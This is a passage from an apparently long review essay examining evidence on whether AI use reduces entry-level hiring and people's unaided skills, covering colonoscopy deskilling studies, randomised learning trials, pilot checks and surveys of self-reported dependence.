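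The size of the gap is uncertain outside ADP's customers. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large census survey. The two sources give similar gaps for professional, information and financial services (23 and 21 points) and differ mostly in education, health and public administration. Changes in how the census bureau weights its survey explain a little of the difference. ADP's sample also has few very small firms, so some young workers may have found jobs in places it doesn't cover. It would be a mistake to apply the 19% to the whole country, but the evidence for a fall in office-based services looks fairly strong.

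Remote work is another possible cause of the fall in junior hiring, and juniors who rarely meet experienced colleagues may also learn less from them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues discuss a study by Lambert and Schindler, which used online career profiles and job postings and found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. When Brynjolfsson's team followed the same method as closely as they could with payroll data, AI exposure still predicted a falling share of juniors among new hires. The two teams also measured seniority differently, so their results may differ for reasons unrelated to remote work.

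### The missing white-collar jobs

*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and the group RAISE US, estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it should. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Like Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the researchers conclude that employers are failing to hire people rather than laying them off.

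The 700,000 is a measured fall, but the 1.5 million is the gap between actual employment, about 31.9 million, and the roughly 33.4 million projected from growth between 2005 and 2019. If growth after 2019 would have been half a percentage point a year slower anyway, the gap would shrink by about 1.2 million. An ageing population could slow growth that much without AI. The researchers themselves mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes.

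A white-collar total also includes workers of every age, so it is weak evidence about training. The report's figures on job postings are more useful. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average for 2021 to 2026. The share hardly changed across the whole economy. This supports the payroll findings, but the fall is modest. Postings are also a weaker measure than payrolls, because an employer can advertise a job and never fill it, and AI makes advertisements easier to write.

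The accounting firm PwC interprets its own data more optimistically. Fortune (2026) reports that PwC's global dataset contains about 11 million early-career postings for 2025, up from 7.3 million in 2018. Some of that rise may come from employers moving their advertisements online. PwC acknowledges that in occupations highly exposed to AI, growth is increasingly in entry-level jobs that call for judgement. Workers have usually developed judgement later in their careers, often by doing the routine tasks that AI now does. If every employer wants beginners who already have judgement, someone other than employers will have to teach it.

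### From fewer beginners to fewer experts

Firms can do well for years while training fewer people, because they still have experts who learned their trade earlier. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that employment in finance, information and professional services has fallen by 1.9% since November 2022 while output has kept growing. Higher productivity gives managers little reason to worry about the next generation.

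Suppose a profession takes on 1,000 beginners a year and 30% of them become experts after ten years, so it gains 300 experts a year. If it starts taking on only 800 beginners a year, the number of new experts will fall to 240 a year, but not until ten years later. Hiring more beginners at that point would take another ten years to raise the number again. First jobs could therefore be a valuable leading indicator of how many experts a profession will gain.

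The forecast assumes that 30% of beginners will still become experts. If firms kept more of the people they hired and that share rose to 37.5%, 800 beginners would still produce 300 experts. This is possible because many professions train more people than they need. Some people may also enter later, after a few years in another job. In the payroll data, workers aged 26 to 30 in the most exposed occupations show a gap of only about 5 points, which is not statistically significant. But many of them found their first job before hiring slowed, so this doesn't show that today's beginners will catch up. To find out, researchers will need to follow people born around 2003 until at least 2033.

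Society may also need fewer experts in an occupation if AI can reliably do most of its work. Human influence depends on how many people can recognise a bad audit or dangerous software and have the authority to stop it. That number could be much smaller than the present workforce, but payroll records can't show how much smaller, or whether the people who remain would be good enough.

Employment figures don't show what beginners learn. An accounting firm could hire as many trainees in 2026 as it did in 2016, but have them approve accounts prepared by AI instead of preparing accounts themselves. The payroll records would look the same. The trainees might learn faster because they see more cases, or they might never learn to notice an error. To find out, the firm could ask every trainee after three years to find the errors in the same set of accounts without AI, and keep the test secret so that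 it could reuse it with later cohorts.

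## Tests in which the AI is taken away

Experiments can show what people are able to do without AI, which enrolments and payrolls can't. Researchers let people learn or work with AI, take it away, and compare their unaided performance with their earlier performance or with a control group's. If the researchers assign the AI at random, a difference between the groups is much stronger evidence of cause than any cohort trend. But most of these experiments have involved a thousand people or fewer, and many lasted less than an hour.

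### Skill lost and learning missed

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, a review of this research, defines the change in a person's unaided capability as

ΔK = K₁ − K₀

where K₀ is what the person can do unaided at the start and K₁ is what the same person can do unaided after a period of using AI.

Suppose pupils who practise with AI improve from 60 to 63 on an unaided test, while pupils who practise without it improve from 60 to 70. ΔK is 3 for the AI group and 10 for the control group, so practising with AI reduced pupils' learning by 7 points, although nobody lost any skill. If the AI group had instead dropped from 60 to 53 while the control group stayed at 60, it would again end up 7 points behind, but because of deskilling, the loss of skill pupils already had. A trial that tests people only at the end can't distinguish the two cases.

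A before-and-after study with no control group can show that people got worse, but not that AI was the reason. The best-known study of doctors has this problem.

### Polish doctors on days without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen while the doctor works.

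*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021. The system switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the same doctors worked with AI on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared examinations without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after, leaving out the first 100 at each centre while doctors got used to it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 28 years of experience.

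Before they began using AI, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, they found one in 145 of 648 examinations done without AI (22.4%). The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), or 21% of its starting level. Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, so the doctors may mostly have been missing less serious growths.

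The doctors found an adenoma in 25.3% of examinations with AI, compared with 22.4% without it in the same months and 28.4% without it in the autumn. A hospital that began measuring only after installing the system would have concluded that AI improved detection. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have exaggerated AI's benefits because the doctors in the control group were already used to AI. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that this is hard to support without checking how each trial was designed.

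The 25.3% detection rate with AI also raises a doubt about the study. If the doctors had only become dependent on AI, switching it on should have brought detection back to at least roughly its old level. The lower rate could mean that something else reduced detection both with and without AI. This is only a hint, because the difference between the aided rate and the old rate was not statistically significant after adjustment.

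One possible explanation is a change in patients. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more people from their waiting lists. The median age of patients examined without AI fell from 62 to 59, and older patients have more adenomas. The researchers adjusted for age, but Zhou thinks the patients probably still differed in other ways. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* lists seasonal variation as another possible explanation, since the study compared autumn with winter.

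A heavier workload could also explain why doctors detected fewer growths. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI arrived. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, argues that tired or hurried doctors could have missed more. But these figures cover only diagnostic examinations, some of which replaced suspended screening examinations, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less. The study had no records of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would help to settle the question.

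The fall was also uneven. Detection dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, and the men's drop could be chance. If the women's rate had stayed the same, the overall fall would have been about 2 points instead of 6. Rates fell more at the two centres that had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually good result tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.

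Osmani also doubts that someone with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits instead. A change in habits seems the most plausible way for AI to have caused the fall. In an experiment cited by Budzyń and colleagues, doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when AI was marking growths. A doctor who has learned to wait for the marker may keep waiting when it is off. That would still be dependence, but a doctor could probably break the habit much faster than relearn a lost skill.

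### Norwegian, Japanese and trainee doctors

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then after it had been removed completely. Mori also worked on the Polish study. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. A polyp is any growth on the bowel wall, including an adenoma.

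| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with over 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's unaided rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last. The less experienced doctors appeared to improve, but mostly because the three who had started with the lowest rates performed few examinations in the last phase. The improvement almost disappeared when the researchers adjusted for which doctor had performed each examination. The results for the experienced doctors are compatible with a fall of up to about 5 points, so a loss as large as the Polish one is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible.

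Both studies could be right. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss in Poland may have been temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The Norwegian measure also leaves out polyps under 5 millimetres, which could include many of the growths that the Polish doctors missed.

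The result for less experienced doctors is harder to interpret. On average, their examinations in the last phase took place about 17 months after those in the first. They would normally have improved in that time, and without a control group the trial can't show whether AI held them back.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a Japanese study by Taishi Okumura and colleagues, covers three years at a hospital that installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, and doctors who already had high rates improved. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) notes that the study covered 53 doctors and did not assign patients at random. The letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) highlights that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the examinations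 without AI, and argues that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. Because patients were not assigned at random, the difference could also mean that sicker patients went to the rooms without AI. Comparing the rooms would then be misleading, but the steady detection rate without AI over time would still be informative.

Young doctors who learn with AI from the start are the ones at risk of non-acquisition, but the little evidence about them is encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three Polish doctors who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. All six then performed 1,000 colonoscopies without AI. Those trained with it found adenomas in 35.5% of examinations, against 30.3% for the others. They also took about a minute longer per examination, perhaps because they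 had learned to look carefully from frequent alerts during training.

The 95% interval for this difference, 2.9 to 7.6 points, makes it look more certain than it is, because the interval reflects the 6,000 patients but the comparison is between two groups of three doctors. One unusually thorough doctor could account for much of the gap. The colonoscopy studies give reason to check how well doctors who use AI perform without it, but they don't establish that AI causes a lasting loss of skill.

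### Pupils and programmers learning something new

Trials with learners can usually assign AI at random, which makes their results easier to interpret. Fan reports that Bastani and colleagues (2025) divided about a thousand pupils into three groups in a Turkish high school mathematics trial. One group practised with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, another with a version that gave hints instead of solutions, and the third without AI. All three groups then took an exam without AI.

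Compared with the control group, which practised without AI, pupils who used the plain chatbot scored 48% higher in practice and 17% lower in the exam. Pupils who used the tutoring version scored 127% higher in practice and did not do detectably worse in the exam.

These changes are relative. If the control group averaged 40 marks out of 100 in both practice and the exam, pupils with the plain chatbot would have scored about 59 in practice and 33 in the exam, and pupils with the tutor about 91 in practice. A teacher who saw only the practice results would have thought both versions were working and missed the harm from the plain one. The tutor's 91 would also have been misleading, because Fan reports no exam gain to match it.

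Professionals can miss out on learning as well. Shen and Tamkin (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic, asked 52 software engineers to complete a basic coding task using a library, a collection of ready-made code, that was new to them. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that everyone could search the web, but only half also had an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations. According to Fan, the AI group did not finish the task significantly faster.

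The engineers had produced working code without learning how it worked. The library was new to them, so they had failed to gain a skill rather than lost one. They did especially badly on questions that asked them to find errors, a skill they would need to check an AI's work. With only 52 people, the size of the effect is uncertain. The quiz also came straight after the task, so it can't show whether the engineers would have caught up after a few more days with the library.

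A trial by Barcaui (2025), also described by Fan, tested participants after a longer delay. The 120 participants studied either with unrestricted use of a chatbot or in the traditional way, then took a surprise test 45 days later. The chatbot group scored 11 percentage points lower. This is some evidence that people don't make up missed learning just because time passes, although these participants presumably had little reason to revise, since they didn't expect a test.

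### Giving up sooner

People may also do worse without AI because they stop trying. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, using three randomised experiments with 1,222 American adults. About half worked through a series of problems with help from GPT-5, which appeared in a sidebar and had already been given the answers. The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and gave everyone the same three final problems. Participants could skip any problem, and they lost no pay for skipping or answering incorrectly. Each experiment took about 15 minutes.

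| Final problems | People analysed | Solved: AI group, control group | Effect in standard deviations | Skipped: AI group, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57%, 74% | −0.45 | 20%, 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71%, 77% | −0.20 | 10%, 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76%, 89% | −0.42 | 8%, 1% |

The second experiment gives the better estimate for fractions. In the first, the researchers tried to exclude people who couldn't do basic fractions by removing anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. But participants with AI could pass this check by copying its answers. The rule removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, so more weak participants stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, everyone took a short test before anyone could use the AI, and similar shares of both groups dropped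 out. The effect was less than half as large as in the first experiment. The increase in skipping was also no longer statistically significant, so the evidence that AI makes people give up is weaker than the evidence that it lowers their scores.

In all three experiments, the difference in skipping was about half as large as the difference in problems solved. If the people who skipped could have solved the problems, up to half of the apparent loss of ability was a loss of willingness. Liu and colleagues suggest that working without AI feels slower and harder after it has been solving problems in seconds. Some participants may also have been annoyed to lose a tool halfway through a task that paid a flat fee. A pupil in an exam, or an engineer whose job depends on the result, has more reason to keep trying.

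Most of the remaining difference probably comes from missed practice. The control group had just worked through 11 or 12 fraction problems and seen the correct answer after each mistake, while many in the AI group had done little arithmetic themselves. This difference in practice is enough to explain a small difference in performance a few minutes later, even if AI damaged no ability they already had.

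### Ways of using AI that did no harm

In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as the control group's 77%. The other 12%, who said they hadn't used the AI, solved 89%.

People who asked the AI for hints may have differed from the start from people who asked for answers, so the results don't show that hints are harmless and answers harmful. The people who didn't use the AI were better at fractions than the control group. Leaving an AI unused can't have made them much better, so they were probably more able or more determined to begin with. The short test at the beginning didn't reveal this, perhaps because its three problems were too easy. Differences between pupils may also explain why heavy users of AI had lower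 PISA scores.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) has a similar limitation, because people doing its logic puzzles chose whether to ask for AI. When they later worked without it, those who had asked solved 3.42 items a minute, and those who hadn't asked solved 3.86.

Trials that randomly assign the type of AI give stronger evidence. One is Bastani and colleagues' trial of a tutoring version. In another, described by Fan, 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI judged and guided their attempts, and their skill improved by almost one standard deviation. In both trials, the AI left the work to the learner. But Fan points out that researchers can assign only the tool, not how people think while using it, so the trials don't prove that doing the work oneself protects learning.

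Hints aren't always better either. In a semester-long trial with 329 students, also described by Fan, AI feedback that told students what to change was about three times as likely to lead to a revision as feedback that only prompted them to reflect. Beginners often didn't know what to do with the reflective prompts.

Unrestricted access to an assistant can improve unaided results. Contractor and Reyes ran a trial with 211 participants, reported in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026). One study session raised the test scores of students without AI by about one standard deviation. Students with AI gained about a quarter of a standard deviation more, and some of that advantage remained a week later. According to Fan, the gains were concentrated among students who asked for explanations, while those who had the assistant generate text lost their gains once they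 no longer had it.

The researchers also found that students who had studied with AI were more likely to break the rules of the unaided test. Leaving out the students who admitted breaking the rules reduced the effect from about 0.27 to 0.15 standard deviations. A withdrawal test measures unaided performance only if people stop using AI, which may be hard to ensure outside an exam hall.

### Pilots and regular checks

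Aviation faced the problem of lost practice decades earlier, when autopilots took over most of the flying on long routes. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner and colleagues, 2014), airline pilots flew a simulator with different amounts of automation. They could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that the automation normally handled, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. This fits research on skill decay, which has found that cognitive skills fade faster than physical ones.

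However, heavy automation has sometimes weakened pilots' manual flying skills, according to aviation research that Budzyń and colleagues cite in their reply to letters about the Polish study. How well pilots keep a skill probably depends on how thoroughly they learned it and how often they still use it.

Airline pilots have to pass simulator checks, typically once or twice a year, that include handling equipment failures and flying by hand. In a simulator, examiners can switch off equipment without putting anyone in danger. Every pilot takes the checks, so the results don't depend on who volunteers, and a pilot who fails has to retrain before carrying passengers again. But a check that concentrates on hand-flying could miss the weaker reasoning that Casner and colleagues found.

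Hospitals could adopt much of this. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in one of the letters, recommend that hospitals measure doctors' performance separately with and without AI and schedule regular practice without it. They also argue that doctors who use AI may be redirecting their attention, for example to checking that they have seen the whole bowel wall, rather than simply losing skill. Hospitals would need to measure this shift in attention too, because they couldn't tell from the adenoma detection rate alone which part of the examination had improved or declined.

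If AI improves detection, switching it off for real patients raises the risk that doctors miss growths, and few professions have a simulator as realistic as a pilot's to use instead. Recorded examinations with known results might be a reasonable substitute, since a doctor could search them for growths without AI and without risk to anyone. However, they would not test how well the doctor steers the camera.

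### From minutes to a generation

Effects found over a few minutes can't be multiplied to estimate the effects of longer use. If every 15 minutes with AI lowered people's unaided arithmetic by 0.2 standard deviations, as in Liu and colleagues' second experiment, an eight-hour day would lower it by more than six, which is absurd, so the effect must level off or wear off at some point. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI, so they can't tell whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

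Researchers could extend these trials to measure recovery by giving both groups the same unaided practice after removing the AI and recording how much more the AI group needed to catch up. Needing ten more fraction problems after an afternoon of quick answers would be a trivial setback, but needing an extra term of lessons would not. The Norwegian results suggest that experienced doctors either recover quickly or lose little. There is no comparable evidence for pupils, whose class will usually have moved on to a new topic by the time anyone notices the gap.

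Age and experience probably matter less than whether someone already has the skill. Shen and Tamkin's engineers were professionals but new to that library, and like the Turkish pupils, they missed out on learning. The three doctors trained with AI were also beginners, but they seem to have done well, perhaps because supervisors were watching and they still had to examine the bowel themselves. A generation that learned with AI could do better or worse than its parents, depending on how schools and employers organise training.

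Studies of longer use have weaker designs, but some point to real losses. Lenharo describes a 2018 study of accountants whose employer removed an automated system, not based on AI, that they had used for more than a decade. The accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. According to Fan, an analysis of 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform found that after ChatGPT came out, pupils spent less time on the kinds of problems it could solve. Their scores on supervised tests of what they remembered then fell, while their unsupervised scores rose. A widening dependence gap would produce this pattern, and better AI can't be the whole explanation, because the supervised scores fell.

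*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice showed more signs of AI use generally improved more slowly. This was not true of users who appeared on the team lists of two elite competitions, the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) and the International Olympiad in Informatics. Among newcomers who reached the ICPC, a larger shift towards AI-style practice was associated with better performance when AI was not allowed. The study suggests that qualifying contests select people who use AI to learn rather than to avoid learning. If so, a country that tested only its best programmers could miss a decline among the rest.

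Like the calculator experiments, randomised trials of AI can miss changes that affect both groups, such as schools teaching less writing because AI can do it. Control groups that have never used AI will also become harder to find. Researchers will therefore need cohort trends to show whether a population's unaided skills are changing, and withdrawal trials to help establish whether AI is the cause.

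The experiments by Liu and colleagues provide evidence for the early steps of gradual disempowerment, in which people practise less when they have AI and then do worse without it. They don't test whether anyone loses influence as a result. Liu and colleagues describe the results as cognitive evidence for gradual disempowerment, which is a stronger claim than 15 minutes of fractions can support.

Whether such a loss would follow depends partly on which skills disappear. A programmer who forgets a library's commands can look them up. Losing the ability to recognise faults in code is more serious, because the programmer may then approve whatever the AI produces. Doctors' ability to detect adenomas without help would matter less if AI were always available and always at least as good as they are. In the Polish study, the AI was switched off on some days, and even with it on, the doctors found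 adenomas less often than before it was introduced.

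## What people say about their own ability and dependence

Surveys can cover thousands of people every year with the same questions, unlike most trials that take AI away, so any long record of dependence on AI will probably include a lot of self-reports. These are easy to misread because surveys cover four different things: how often people use AI, how able they feel without it, whether they feel dependent on it, and whether they fear losing skills to it. Someone can score high on one and low on another. A translator may use AI all day and feel fully able to work without it, while a pupil who has never used a chatbot may worry about how chatbots affect people's thinking.

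### Four questions and their answers

Use is the easiest of the four to measure. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws on a panel of American employees that the polling company recruits at random, and Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) covers more than 1,500 Americans aged 14 to 29. On dependence, *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 poll of American adults. On feared losses, *More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey by RAND, a research organisation. The sample was nationally representative, according to eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises* (2026), and numbered 1,214, according to MeriTalk SLG.

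Good figures on how able people feel without AI are much harder to find. Fizz's *Gen Z Wants to Quit AI, But Can't* (2026), a press release from a social media app, comes close. It reports answers from 5,282 college students, but students who answer an app's questions may differ from other students.

| Question | Who answered | Answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often they use AI | Americans aged 14 to 29 | 22% daily, 29% weekly, 19% never | Gallup |
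| How often they use AI at work | US employees, August 2026 | 16% daily, 32% at least a few times a week | Gallup |
| How able they feel without it | College students who use AI most | Two in three say school would be much harder | Fizz |
| Whether they feel dependent | US adults who use chatbots | 39% say they are growing overly dependent | Rainie and Anderson |
| Whether they fear losing skills | Americans aged 14 to 29 | 42% expect AI to hurt critical thinking | Gallup |
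| Whether they fear losing skills | US students, December 2025 | 67% say AI harms critical thinking | Schwartz and Diliberti |

The last two rows differ by 25 points, although both concern young Americans and critical thinking. Gallup asked about effects on "your lives" and let people answer that AI would neither help nor hurt. RAND asked about using AI for schoolwork, and many respondents can't have been describing themselves. According to CSBA's *Students express mixed feelings on AI use for homework*, 78% of students who don't use AI said it harms critical thinking, compared with 60% of those who do. Heather Schwartz told Education Week that believing AI harms your critical thinking doesn't prove that it does.

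Summaries can also change what people appear to have said. Gallup writes that eight in ten young people think AI tools are likely to make it harder "for them" to learn. The question it printed was whether AI designed mainly to complete tasks faster will make learning more difficult in the future. Someone could answer yes while expecting no difficulty themselves.

Even reports of how often people use AI need careful reading. In Forrest (2026), *What UK Teenagers think in 2026*, 60% of 2,087 British teenagers say they use generative AI, and 23% of those users do so daily or almost daily, which is about 14% of all the teenagers surveyed. People may also hide their use, as some of the pupils in PISA probably did. Lin (2026), *Only 18% of Gen Z workers want to build AI skills*, reports a survey of more than 1,800 American white-collar workers in which 58% of those under 30 said they use AI at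 work, compared with 67% of Generation X. Young workers may really use AI less, but Lin also describes their fear that colleagues will think less of them for using it.

### Effort, confidence and the word "dependent"

In a 2025 survey, researchers from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University asked 319 knowledge workers about 936 tasks they had done with AI. The main result, as Brookings summarises it, is that the more confidence workers had in the AI, the less critical thinking they reported. The paper's title accurately describes this as "self-reported reductions in cognitive effort".

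People may put in less effort because they are skilled. An experienced lawyer can check a routine clause with hardly any effort, while a trainee may spend an hour on it and still miss a mistake. Workers may also trust AI most on easy tasks, which need little critical thinking anyway. Years of low effort might well lead to lost skill, but the survey took place at one time and gave nobody an unaided test, so it can't show whether those who reported less effort had become worse at anything. It does show how people think they divide the work with AI.

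In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) asked students and staff at a German technical university about their confidence three times over six months. The share who felt able to solve difficult problems on their own fell from 90.0% to 85.7% and then to 72.7%, while daily AI use rose from 52.4% to 95.7%.

The samples behind this apparent early warning are very small. The three waves had 21, 36 and 23 participants, and not all of them answered every question. The fall from 90.0% to 72.7% is from 18 of 20 people to 16 of 22, so it would have disappeared if four more people in the last wave had been confident. The participants also changed, since at least 15 of the 36 people in the second wave were new and at least 13 of the 36 had left by the third. Students made up 43% of the first wave and 61% of the last. These changes in who took part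 could explain the whole decline, and Hümmer and colleagues call their findings exploratory.

Even a real fall in confidence could mean several things. People may have lost skill, realised that they had overrated themselves, or started to compare themselves with a chatbot that solves such problems in seconds.

The word "dependent" is also imprecise. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) reports a summer 2025 survey of 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. About a quarter of them, 74 people, agreed that they were dependent on chatbots. As a group, however, these 74 did not score as dependent on the scales researchers have developed to measure dependence, and at least half of them disagreed even with the statement "I rely too much on AI chatbots".

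The most likely reason is that these scales draw on addiction research. Their questions cover whether people feel anxious without a chatbot or couldn't bear to lose it. The young adults mostly meant more practical things, such as asking the chatbot first, handing over decisions and feeling their own abilities fade. One programmer described writing less code and reviewing more, and thought coding skills were deteriorating as a result. People can also depend on something without thinking they depend on it too much, as most do with electricity.

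The 74 used chatbots more often than the others (typically several times a day, rather than several times a week), but they didn't stay noticeably longer. A survey that records only hours of use could therefore miss them. Milton and colleagues recruited through an online research platform and a newsletter for interns, so their results don't show that a quarter of young Americans in general would call themselves dependent. The programmer may be right about the decline, but the study can't confirm it because it didn't test anyone's skills.

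### How wrong people can be

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared programmers' self-reports of how AI affected their speed with measured working times. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 programmers completed 246 tasks on software projects they already knew well. The researchers randomly chose the tasks on which the programmers could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

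On a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the programmers would on average have needed 119 minutes with it but reported about 80. They had just done about 15 tasks each, some with AI and some without, so they were much better placed to judge than most survey respondents. They may have reported how hard the time felt instead of how long it was, because waiting for an AI to finish may feel like less work than typing.

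The slowdown finding is out of date. METR later ran a similar experiment with newer tools and found signs of a speed-up. It couldn't reliably measure the size of the speed-up because many programmers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. AI probably helped most with those tasks, so leaving them out would have understated the speed-up.

METR's programmers misjudged their speed with AI. Judging their skill without it is probably harder, because someone who hasn't written a report unaided for a year has no recent experience to go on, and may remember being better or worse than they are now. In the navigation studies, drivers' ratings of their own sense of direction were also a poor guide to how they did in virtual mazes.

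People can also overrate how well they did with AI, even when they did better than people without it. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (Fernandes and colleagues, 2026), 246 people used ChatGPT to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. They scored about 3 points higher than earlier test-takers had without AI, but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. People who knew more about AI tended to judge themselves less accurately. The experiment doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the whole error, because many people overrate themselves without AI.

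Hümmer and colleagues report a still larger gap on their hardest problem, a calculation of maximum profit under several constraints. In the last wave, 93.8% believed the AI's solution was correct, but only 47.8% of answers were. The two percentages may describe different groups, because only participants who had used ChatGPT were supposed to rate its solution, while the accuracy figure covers all submitted answers. Some of the wrong answers could have come from people who worked alone.

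### Why comparing generations is harder still

Self-reports can show the correct trend in skill across cohorts even when people misjudge themselves, as long as every cohort is wrong by the same amount. If every cohort rates itself 10 points too high, a fall in true skill from 70 to 60 appears as a fall from 80 to 70. The trend becomes unreliable when the error changes between cohorts, and there are at least three reasons to expect that it will.

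People judge themselves against those around them. A 20-year-old who is asked whether she is good at writing thinks of her classmates, not of students in 1995. Suppose the average score was 70 in an older cohort and is 60 in hers. Someone who scored 75 in the older cohort and someone who scores 65 in hers would both feel slightly above average, so their self-ratings would not show the 10-point decline. Self-ratings could still reveal that heavy AI users are falling behind light users of the same age, because the heavy users would be comparing themselves with people who have not declined.

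The meaning of the task can also change. When most people draft with AI, being good at writing may come to include choosing a good prompt and fixing the result. Suppose one cohort could write at a level of 70 before chatbots, and a later one writes at 55 alone and at 85 with AI. If the later cohort answers with the tool in mind, its reported ability will be 15 points higher than the earlier cohort's, even though its unaided ability is 15 points lower. There is a hint of this in Milton and colleagues' results, where people who called themselves dependent agreed more strongly than others that they used chatbots to improve their abilities. Adding "without AI" to the question helps, but only if respondents can still imagine doing the task that way.

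The third difficulty is that people pick up alarm about AI from the news, teachers and parents. In Gallup's survey, 59% of schoolchildren had talked with their parents about AI, and 79% of those had discussed the risk of relying on it too much. Nearly half of all the schoolchildren had therefore discussed overreliance at home before Gallup surveyed them. Parents also differ in what they tell their children. *Higher-Income Parents Use AI More* (Diliberti, 2026) found that better-off parents encourage their teenagers to use AI more.

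Opinions about AI change much faster than skills are likely to. Gallup found that the share of American adults aged 18 to 29 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. In the RAND surveys, the share of students who say AI harms critical thinking rose from 54% to 67% within a year. More students were using AI by the end, and users worry less than non-users, so this shift alone should have lowered the overall share by about 2.5 points (14% of students moving between groups that differ by 18 points). Worry must therefore have grown among users, non-users or both. Users could have noticed harm to themselves, but non-users can only have heard about such harm or seen it in others.

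Alarm about AI distorts comparisons between generations if one generation is more alarmed than another. Brookings cites a workplace survey in which 46% of Generation Z workers, against 39% of all workers, said AI was making them "dumber". Young workers may be losing more skill or failing to learn, but general pessimism about AI could also explain a difference of only 7 points. McClain (2026), in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*, found that young adults are the most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves. People who are more pessimistic about AI in general will probably also give more pessimistic answers about its effect on their own minds.

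People also seem readier to see decline in others than in themselves. Rogelberg reports in *Gen Z believes using AI is making their colleagues dumb and lazy* that nearly 80% of Generation Z think AI makes people lazier. In Rainie and Anderson's poll, 51% of chatbot users said they felt lazy or took easy shortcuts at least some of the time. The surveys asked different groups, so the gap is only suggestive. Still, answers to a question about "people" are opinions about society and shouldn't be counted as reports of the respondents' own experience.

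### When the answer matters in itself

Self-reports still have some use, because human influence depends partly on people's beliefs and habits, and asking people is a reasonable way to find out about them.

Self-reports can show how much people rely on AI. The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 American teenagers in autumn 2025, which found that 54% had used chatbots for schoolwork and 10% used them for all or most of it. The 10% figure is more useful because those teenagers may be getting very little practice. If that share rose to 30%, that would be a good reason to test those pupils without AI, even if nobody's scores had fallen yet.

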